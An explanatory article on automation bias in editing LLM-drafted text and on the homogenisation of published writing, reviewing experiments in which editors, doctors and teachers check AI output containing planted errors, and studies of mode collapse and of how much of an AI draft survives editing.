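# Automation bias in editing AI-generated text, and the homogenisation of published content

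## What automation bias and homogenisation mean in publishing

Publishers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, to draft, rewrite and summarise, and they rely on a person to check the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement, may let a model's mistakes reach readers. Homogenisation, in which texts by different authors or outlets become more alike, may follow when many publishers use the same few models. Psychologists and engineers have studied automation bias for decades, often in aviation, while research on homogenisation by LLMs is much newer.

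Suppose an editor at a city news site receives a model's 600-word draft about a council vote to cap rents. The draft reads well, but it includes a made-up quotation attributed to a council member. It also relies on five sources: a landlords' association, two property developers, an economist who opposes rent control and the mayor's office. All five exist, and the draft reports their views correctly.

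To check the quotation, the editor finds the recording of the meeting or phones the council member. The quotation marks show her what to check, and the council member either said the words or didn't. The choice of sources is harder to check because no sentence in the draft is false. She would have to find out who else had a stake in the vote, whether tenants' groups spoke at the meeting and how much space they deserve, which amounts to reporting the story again. A consistent lean of this kind, in sources, wording, emphasis or opinion, is called a slant, as distinct from a factual error. To see whether the model leans the same way every week, she would need to compare a month of drafts, because a single draft can't show a pattern.

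### Automation bias and its neighbours

The standard terms come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on research done in close collaboration with Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

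One of Skitka's experiments shows both. Eighty undergraduates worked at a simulated flight display with a tracking task, a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave recommendations that the instruments contradicted on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one student followed none.

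These students underestimated the machine, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so a general awareness that it could fail did not protect them. They also gave more correct responses overall than the students without it, 88.67 against 83.68. A publisher that adopts a model could likewise make fewer mistakes in total and still print a kind of mistake that it never printed before.

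*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this work together with research on complacency, which earlier authors had usually treated separately. Complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as can happen on a busy news desk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The cockpit figures therefore shouldn't be applied to editing.

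The terms carry over fairly well. If the editor approves the invented quotation, she commits an error of commission. If she doesn't notice that tenants are missing, because nothing in the draft pointed to the gap, she commits an error of omission. The second term fits less closely because a drafting model, unlike a flight aid, isn't meant to raise alarms. But an editor who takes a clean draft as a sign that the reporting is complete relies on the draft in much the same way.

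Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject machine output because a machine made it, even when the output is good. Human-factors researchers use the older terms misuse, for relying on automation too much, and disuse, for relying on it too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse. An editor who has twice been embarrassed by a model's output may spend months rewriting sound paragraphs, which takes time and can introduce new errors.

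Anchoring means staying close to the first version one sees when judging or revising. A colleague's weak first draft has the same effect as a model's, and the editor does not have to trust either one. The editor may dislike the model and strike out the quotation, yet still keep the five sources in the same order.

Deception is also different from automation bias, because an editor who buys a freelance article without knowing that a model wrote it has not deferred to a machine. Detection may help her, since *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) finds that both software and expert readers can recognise the stylistic signature of LLM text. It does not help the editor with the rent story, who already knows that a model wrote her draft.

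### Why prose is harder to check than an alarm

The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right, but editors have no such instrument for most of a news article. A date has one correct value, while a headline, an emphasis or a choice of whom to quote has several acceptable ones, and an editor can defend nearly any of them individually. The effort of checking also matters. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations from an AI reduced over-reliance when checking its answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. That condition holds for quotations but mostly not for the selection of sources.

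Readers also tend to trust well-written text. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) draws on a long line of psychology research in which people take ease of reading as a sign of truth and assume that an articulate machine is competent. This habit made sense when polished writing took effort and often came from someone who knew the subject. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes a "Fluency Trap" in which readers still give fluent text the credit it earned when it was harder to produce. In its user study, people without any extra signals gave fluent false text a mean rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. This result does not show that no difference exists, and editors, unlike people rating a text, can ring a source. Still, the ratings give no hint that readers can spot false text from the prose alone.

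Citations can reassure in the same way. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that the fluency of model answers and the way they cited sources affected how people judged them and could hide factual errors. Verifying the answers was also a substantial burden for the study's evaluators and analysts, even though it was their only task.

An omission is even harder to catch because, unlike a doubtful quotation, it leaves nothing on the page for an editor to underline. If a draft doesn't mention a tenants' union, she will notice only if she already knows that the union exists.

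### Why models tend towards common text

Much of the narrowing in AI-generated text seems to come from tuning, when developers train a language model further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Before tuning, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the preceding text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this objective by itself favours likely continuations and smooths over unusual ones. That probably goes too far, because a model that had learned the true spread of human answers, and drew from it at random, would give rare answers as often as people do.

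Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people who do the rating. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, and asked whether the more typical response in each pair, the one to which an untuned model gave a higher probability, also got a higher score for helpfulness. It did. In their formula the score is

r = r_true + α log p

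where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, p is its probability under the untuned model and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. With no taste for the typical, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the untuned model used as the yardstick. Equal correctness does not mean equal quality, of course, and some typical answers may simply be clearer.

Tuning then amplifies the preference. Among equally useful answers, the best-scoring model raises each original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the untuned one. Take three equally good opening sentences with original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If γ is 2, they end up at about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. As γ grows, the probability of the most common opening approaches 100 per cent. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates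 this end state, which researchers call mode collapse, with five separate requests for a joke about coffee that all produced the same joke.

Training before the preference-rating stage can also make a model's output less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of one open model, Olmo 3, through successive stages of training. The version that learned from the worked answers of two other models lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage, before any preference tuning. A version trained on broader examples lost 38% at the same stage and a further 23% in preference tuning. Particular training documents can also influence what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053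 stories in its training data.

How varied a model's output is depends on the model and its training data, so narrow output is not inevitable and one has to measure it case by case. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and divided the figure for the model's answers by the figure for human answers. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the population. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough further training on real survey answers, all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models began with more variety than the human solutions. A publisher that uses a general-purpose model without further training gets whatever variety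 the developer's training left in it.

### Style, content and viewpoint

Homogenisation can occur in style (vocabulary, sentence structure and tone), content (facts, examples and arguments) and viewpoint (the range of sources, framings and positions on an issue). Ten articles about the rent cap could share a cadence but quote different people, or differ in style but all rely on the landlords' association. Similarity at one level is therefore little evidence of similarity at another, and research supports treating the levels separately.

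Nature Asia (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts that found LLMs made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found nearly the reverse. When their tuned models answered the same prompt repeatedly, the answers became more similar in meaning, while their wording stayed varied or became more so. On story prompts, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The two findings are compatible because people who ask a model to polish their writing provide the content themselves, whereas a model given only a short prompt has to generate it.

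Even polishing may change a text's content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 and found significant changes in meaning even when the models were told to correct only grammar. One student had concluded that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In the corrected version, America is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently, which is a different opinion. A measure of overall meaning could easily miss a change of that size, even though it is the change that matters on an opinion page.

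LLM essays can also repeat the same arguments while differing in the positions they take. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays from five LLMs with human contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, against 3.4% of those from the models. Yet on questions with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human ones. When the researchers asked for varied answers, the models' support fell to 49.6%, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. An editor who only counted essays for and against would have missed this narrower range. The human share of unique arguments may be somewhat high because the newspaper had invited these writers to a debate, and ordinary columns might repeat each other more.

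### The strong thesis

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, that LLMs are standardising language, perspective and reasoning. In their account, the models reproduce the dominant patterns in their training data, which lean towards Western, affluent and highly educated writers, and training strengthens those patterns. Very large numbers of people then use the same few systems, whose output shapes how they write and think. Their writing becomes training data for later models, which reinforces the standardisation. Sourati told USC Dornsife that the result is "standardized expressions and thoughts across users".

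Sourati and colleagues grant that standardisation has some benefits, since too much diversity hinders coordination and communication, and a standard language can reduce bias against speakers of nonstandard dialects. They also list the lack of long-term studies among the open questions. Much of their evidence comes from model output on its own or from short experiments with individual writers. Published text also shows reasoning only indirectly. Their thesis, a prediction about society at large, could be right about style but wrong about the rest.

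For it to hold in publishing, four things have to happen in turn. Models have to repeat the same errors or the same slant across many requests. The people who check the text have to let enough of it through. Many publications then have to rely on models that err or slant the same way, so that the faults add up instead of cancelling out. Finally, the range of information open to the public has to shrink, which the first three steps don't guarantee. Ten news sites might carry the same account of the rent vote while the tenants' union publishes its own, and how much is lost depends on how many people see the union's account.

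## Experiments in which reviewers face planted errors

To measure how often reviewers let a model's mistakes through, researchers plant errors in machine output, or in text they present as machine output. They know the correct version of each error, mix the errors with sound material and count what reviewers approve. In ordinary work nobody has a complete list of the errors in a draft, so nobody can tell how many an editor missed. Researchers who plant the errors have that list, but they also choose how many errors there are and how obvious they look, and both choices can have a large effect on the result.

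### Counting what gets through

A reviewer can accept something wrong or reject something right. Undercorrection and overcorrection count these mistakes separately:

undercorrection = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

overcorrection = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose the draft about the rent cap makes 20 checkable statements, four of them wrong. The editor fixes one error and passes the other three, so her undercorrection is 3/4, or 75%. She also changes two of the 16 correct statements, so her overcorrection is 2/16, or 12.5%. She has judged 15 of the 20 statements correctly, an accuracy of 75%. A colleague who approved the whole draft unread would have scored 80%, because 16 statements were already correct. When most of a text is correct, a reviewer can get a high accuracy score without checking anything.

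The two rates also tend to trade off. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong from right) from her criterion (how much evidence she wants before she objects). An editor who decides to query every figure has changed her criterion. She will catch more errors and disturb more good sentences, but she is no better at telling them apart.

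Neither rate shows why an editor missed an error. She may have missed it because of automation bias, but also because the material was hard or she was tired. To separate these causes, an experiment needs a comparison group, whose members could either do the job without the machine or see the same errors and believe that a colleague made them. Several of the experiments have no such group.

### Single values with the evidence alongside

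Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online participants ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the value was correct. One value, for example, gave a company's Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions other than those from the energy it buys) as 533 tonnes in 2020. The researchers had prepared the values by hand so that they could control which ones were wrong, imitating errors that LLMs had made on such tables.

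The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong, while the others only had to flag it. In the first three tables, the AI's values were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four with wrong values and three with correct ones. Participants averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with the 43% they would have scored by approving everything.

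Having to type made participants object less, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones. Beck and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports accuracy of 68% with the typing and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared when they adjusted for the participants' characteristics and the time they took. These figures suggest that participants needed more evidence before they would object, rather than that they became worse at judging. The abstract of the published article, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, could give the impression that their judgement got worse, because it reports the drop in corrections and the rise in accepted errors but no result for overall accuracy. The reluctance to object still matters to a publisher, because printing a false figure usually does more harm than raising a needless query.

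The bonus made no meaningful difference, but a small chance of £0.75 may be a weak incentive, and a journalist with her name on the story has more at stake. The first three tables made no difference either. This is more surprising, because earlier research found that people rely more on a system when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged every table afresh. Three tables may also be too few to build or destroy trust.

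Reviewers' firm beliefs about AI may affect how well they check its output. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation, and their answers predicted performance better than demographics did. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign people to be sceptical, so some other trait that goes with scepticism may explain the difference. A publisher that leaves the checking to its keenest users of AI may still be choosing people who miss more errors.

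How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught about 82% of misspelt values, such as those with two digits confused, and 77% of values that came from the wrong cell of the table, for instance from another year. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding one of the task's rules. One value was correct, but recognising this required knowing two different ways of accounting for bought energy, and just 21% of participants judged it correctly. At most seven values were wrong, across four types of error, so each percentage rests on very few tables and could change considerably with a different selection.

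The ranking is still plausible. In the rent story, a wrong vote count is like a value from the wrong cell, because the editor can check it against the council's record. A sentence that misstates which flats the cap covers is more like the broken rule, because she has to understand the ordinance to notice the error.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that read the tables without an AI suggestion. Some people who missed the rule errors might have misread the same tables unaided. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what changes the rate of misses, but not about how many misses the AI caused.

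### Errors inside a whole message

An editor usually gets a page of text and has to decide for herself what to check, rather than a single value with a question attached. Biro and colleagues gave doctors a task closer to this in a 2025 study for *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patients' messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctors could edit before they "sent" it in the simulation.

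Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a typo in a drug name, outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the error in each of the four flawed drafts. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A publisher therefore can't prove that a person checked a text by showing from its edit history that the person changed it.

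Nineteen of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts contained no error. This is reasonable, but they did not compare these doctors with others who wrote their own replies or checked a colleague's, and busy doctors may also miss a wrong drug name in a message from a nurse. The numbers are also rough, because with only 20 participants, a percentage moves by ten points if two of them answer differently.

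Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, even though omissions might seem the hardest flaws to catch. This is weak evidence because there were only four flawed drafts. The doctors could also compare the draft with the patient's message, which described the symptoms, while the editor of the rent story had nothing to compare the draft with.

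In Fox and colleagues' own experiment, machine reviewers were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. The researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single planted error, and asked AI judges to score each note against the transcript of the consultation. On a scale where 1 means the judge always scores the flawed note lower and 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one was missing. A publisher that uses a second model to check drafts before the editor sees them may therefore get useful help with false statements but very little with omissions.

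### What the machine adds to the errors

Researchers compared proofreading with and without software help long before LLMs. In 2005 Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues published a test of the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word. In an early version of the study, which the San Mateo Daily Journal described, 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with the checker's red and green underlining. Without the underlining, students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, made an average of five errors, against 12.3 for students with lower scores. With it, the averages were 16 and 17. The higher scorers' advantage almost disappeared, but each group had only about eight students, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

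The full experiment had 65 students and a letter with 15 planted items. Five were real errors that the software underlined, five were real errors that it missed, and five were correct passages that it underlined by mistake. The software helped students, especially weaker readers, with the errors it underlined. But both weaker and stronger readers made errors of commission, spoiling correct passages because the software had underlined them. Stronger readers also made errors of omission. With the software on, they left about twice as many of the unmarked errors in place as they did with it off. They seem to have taken the lack of an underline to mean that a sentence was correct.

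This is better evidence of automation bias in editing than the larger, newer experiments provide, because some students did the same job without the software. It applies most directly to editors who use an AI tool to find mistakes, and less to those who receive a draft from a model, with no errors underlined.

The other useful comparison keeps the error the same and changes only its supposed author. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of this kind with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Its five answers were each listed as correct or incorrect, so the fair mark was easy to work out. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and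 the suggestion was too lenient. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI grader had.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.39 points if it came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from the AI, a difference of about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location raised the difference to 0.30 points, the basis for the 22% increase that Goulas and colleagues report.

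When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference, but the margin of error, from −0.63 to 0.41 points, includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A joint analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks.

Most of the teachers' error was present even when they thought a colleague had suggested the mark, and the AI label added a smaller amount. Part of that error may be ordinary disagreement about grading, since no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. If editing works similarly, many of the mistakes editors miss in a model's draft are ones they would also miss in a junior reporter's. But a model can produce many more drafts, and it may repeat the same mistake in all of them.

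Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the extra deference to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent. This explanation is shaky because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the human grader's ability higher whether the suggestion was harsh or lenient. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a higher degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but they are consistent with the finding that people who like AI accept more of its errors.

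People can also trust a machine too little and still check its work too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but put in less effort when the AI was confident. An editor who argues with the model wherever she has an opinion and skims the rest would fit this description, and it would be hard to say whether she shows automation bias or algorithm aversion.

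### Slant instead of false facts

A slant is harder to plant than a wrong number, because there is no agreed correct version to compare it with. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, tested something similar with single sentences. They mixed 20 gender-biased statements from Google's Spanish-language search suggestions, such as that men suppress their feelings, with 20 human-written statements about well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. They asked 122 Spanish speakers to rate their agreement from 1 to 5. In one condition, participants learned that an AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones, and in the other they were told nothing about the source.

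The biased statements got a median rating of 3 (neutral), and the factual ones a 4. Telling people about the AI did not change their agreement with the biased statements or slow them down (the median time was 2.93 seconds without the notice and 2.97 with it). However, the notice did make people take about 0.3 seconds longer over human-written statements.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI content less closely than human content. Their data don't really support this, since the notice made little difference and people agreed less with the biased statements anyway. The lower ratings also don't prove that participants noticed a bias, because participants may just have thought the statements were less true. The modest practical finding is that a general notice that some of the material comes from an AI did not make people more critical of stereotypes.

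Rating a sentence also differs greatly from editing an article, where the slant can lie in the choice of sources. In a test closer to real editing, researchers would remove one side's sources from drafts, give the drafts to editors, and count how many editors asked for those sources.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, the first to examine the effect, missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

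Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that there was nothing there (a shift in criterion), but their ability to tell a target from everything else (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The emissions task showed a similar pattern when people had to type their corrections. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished, but the direction was very consistent. Professional experience did not reliably change the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were susceptible to the effect, and describes it as stubborn.

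All of this research concerns visual search, in images such as mammograms, luggage scans and screens full of letters. Someone looking for a weapon knows roughly what it looks like, but an editor doesn't know what form the next error will take. Applying the research to editing is still a reasonable analogy, because an editor who has read a long run of clean drafts has the same reason to expect nothing.

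If the analogy holds, better models still mean fewer errors in print. At Wolfe's two miss rates, a reviewer who checks 1,000 statements, 500 of them wrong, misses 7% of the errors and lets 35 through. If only ten are wrong, she misses 30% and lets three through. But she then removes only 70% of the errors instead of 93%, for the same amount of reading. A publisher that keeps the same review step while its models improve should expect that step to catch a shrinking share of the errors.

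The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If developers get rid of misspelt names and copying mistakes first, reviewers will mostly face errors like the broken rules in the emissions task. Participants caught 31% of those.

Errors were much more common in the planted-error experiments than they would be in a newsroom, which would soon stop using a model that was wrong so often. In the emissions task, 40% or 70% of the values were wrong, depending on the group, and in Biro's test 22% of the drafts were flawed. The experiments may therefore understate the share of errors that editors miss when errors are rare.

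Some evidence counts against this worry. Participants in the emissions task who began with three correct values were no less careful afterwards than those who began with three wrong ones. Caruso and colleagues also found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they warn that laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate it. Editors, by contrast, usually learn of a mistake days later, if at all.

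However, the effect can appear without feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew in advance how common the cancerous cells would be, and after practice they got no feedback. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate.

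The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three readers catches an error with probability p, independently of the others, then a majority of them catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 1/3, roughly the rate at which Biro's doctors caught the flawed drafts, a majority of three would catch only 26%. If a single objection is enough to hold a story, the same three readers would catch 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%. So a second and third reader can be worth having, provided that one of them can stop the text alone. The real gain would be smaller than this, because colleagues who read the same fluent draft with the same expectations will tend to miss the same errors.

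Researchers don't agree on why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues stress the shift in the criterion, while Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, conclude from an experiment with 60 people that the main cause is wandering attention. Both could well affect an editor reading her fortieth clean summary of the day. Expectations about the error rate can matter even for a checker whose mind does not wander. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of short financial briefs looked up more of the underlying figures when it had accurate information that errors were more common.

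### How far the results apply to editors

Planted-error experiments with professional editors or fact-checkers are hard to find, if any exist. The nearest evidence comes from *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), in which professional journalists missed several errors that an AI tool had introduced into their video scripts, though the errors were not planted. Figures on detection have to come from studies of other groups.

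Crowdworkers are the weakest substitute for editors. They lack training in the subject, they don't face complaints from readers, and their fee depends little on the outcome. But the emissions task was easier than editing, because they saw one value at a time, with the source on the same screen, and were asked directly whether the value was right. An editor has the training and the motive, but she has to notice that a statement needs checking and then find a source to check it against. It isn't clear which difference matters more, so the 82%, 77% and 31% are better evidence for the order of difficulty than for the rates to expect in a newsroom.

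Doctors are more comparable to editors because they are experts with a professional duty to get the answer right, and Biro's participants worked on complete pieces of text in which nothing pointed to the error. Their poor results make it hard to argue that expertise alone solves the problem. But the exercise was a simulation with no real patient, and doctors answer messages between other duties, while checking text is a large part of an editor's job.

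The teachers were also experienced, averaging almost 20 years in the profession, and judging other people's work is part of their job. But each of them marked only one exercise, with the right answer practically supplied. Goulas and colleagues designed it that way to isolate the effect of the label, and they note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could push real graders towards either more reliance on the AI or more independent judgement.

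Only the Greek experiment compared an AI's error with the same error from a person, and only Galletta's had people do the same task unaided. Neither involved text that a model had written. An experiment that combined the two designs would give two groups of professional editors the same flawed article, tell one group that a model wrote it and the other that a colleague did, and ask a third group to write the story themselves from the notes behind the article. It would also have to let the editors edit freely, because they do more than accept or reject statements, and rewriting a paragraph may remove an error that nobody noticed.

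## Experiments in which people edit machine-written drafts

Readers see the model's wording wherever an editor leaves a draft unchanged. To measure how much of a draft survives, researchers let people edit it freely and compare the result with the original. Most of these experiments plant no errors, so they show more about the draft's influence than about how often people catch mistakes.

### Scientific abstracts with and without a label

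Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, took 45 computer science papers from 2024 and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a second abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They then recruited 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to prepare three abstracts each for an imaginary conference. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either the original human abstracts or the AI ones, and randomly chose which participants to tell which kind they had.

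Participants received $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers voted to accept one of their three abstracts, picked at random, which gave them a reason to edit carefully. The 159 reviewers did not know which drafts came from the model. They compared each edited abstract with the published original on a scale from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as a vote to accept.

The main measure was edit distance, here the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

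| Draft | Did participants know the source? | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Among people who did not know the source, those given AI abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters than those given human ones, according to the researchers' regression. The AI abstracts also received higher readability ratings, averaging 73 out of 100, compared with 68 for the human ones. People who found an abstract readable edited it less, whether AI or a human had written it. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more heavily than the human ones.

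On average, participants edited both human and AI abstracts less when they knew the source. The average amount of editing fell by 62 characters for human abstracts, perhaps because people hesitate to correct an expert. It fell by 35 for AI abstracts, which could easily be chance. Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits when participants knew the source, but by their own averages those abstracts were edited less.

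Reviewers accepted similar shares of abstracts in all four groups. The largest difference was between AI abstracts with and without the label, and the evidence for it is weak at best (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues link it to the amount of editing, because more heavily edited abstracts did better with reviewers. This explanation fits poorly, since participants who knew about the AI changed fewer characters. If the gain with the label is real, it more likely comes from what they chose to change.

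### Bias or a better draft?

The 63-character gap is poor evidence of automation bias, because nobody had told these participants that a machine was involved. Some probably guessed, but those who said they could usually recognise AI text made larger edits to the AI abstracts than those who said they couldn't. This difference became unreliable once the researchers adjusted for confidence and other characteristics.

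A better test compares people who edited the same abstracts with and without a label, and it shows little deference to AI in particular. People edited less when the abstracts were labelled as either AI-written or human-written. The reduction was somewhat larger with the human label, but the difference (about 28 characters) is well within chance. However, people who said they would use AI for their own writing edited AI abstracts much less when they knew the source. This agrees with the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, where people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values. But it is one of many subgroup comparisons, and someone should repeat it before a publisher relies on it.

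The simpler explanation for the lighter editing is that the AI drafts were better. Text that reads well needs less work, and reviewers liked the edited AI abstracts about as much as the edited human ones. However, nobody counted factual errors in the edited versions. The reviewers compared the abstracts with each other but not with the full papers, so they could have missed a subtle overstatement. People with doctorates may have edited more heavily because they saw faults the others missed, or only because they have firmer tastes in prose. A count of characters can't distinguish between these explanations.

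### What editing leaves in place

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, went back to the keystroke recordings from this experiment. After dropping 22 sessions in which participants appeared to have used AI, they had 869 sessions containing about 236,000 edits. They scored the abstracts before and after editing on five features of style that software can compute:

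- Agency is higher when sentences make clear who is doing what.
- Economy is higher when the text avoids filler and dense strings of nouns.
- Structure is higher when the subject and main verb come early and close together.
- Coherence is higher when sentences connect with each other and put new information last.
- Framing concerns where the context and the main claim appear.

Each score averages several measures, each expressed in units of its standard deviation among the original abstracts. The researchers then compared the AI and human versions for each of the 45 papers.

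Before editing, the AI abstracts scored higher on agency and structure and lower on coherence. After editing, the gap had narrowed from 0.24 to 0.20 for agency, from 0.16 to 0.11 for structure and from 0.25 to 0.18 for coherence. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that human editors fail to alter the differences between the two kinds of text. This is a little too strong, because each gap narrowed by between a sixth and a third, but most of each gap remained after an average of about 270 edits per session.

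A cruder test gave a similar result. Hazra and colleagues ran the edited AI abstracts through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which still classified about four in five as AI-generated.

Weak editing can homogenise published texts when many authors start from the same model. If editing removes only a small part of the model's patterns, their texts will share the rest, even when each author works carefully and alone. Da Silva and colleagues warn of this, but their comparison doesn't quite establish it. AI and human abstracts still differed on average after editing, but the AI abstracts could all lean in one direction and still differ widely from each other. The standard deviations in their appendix give some evidence of similarity. After editing, the abstracts that began with the model varied less than those that began with a person on four of the five features (0.31 against 0.42 for coherence,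 for example), but more on framing. All five are features of style, so they can't show whether the edited abstracts select the same findings or make the same claims.

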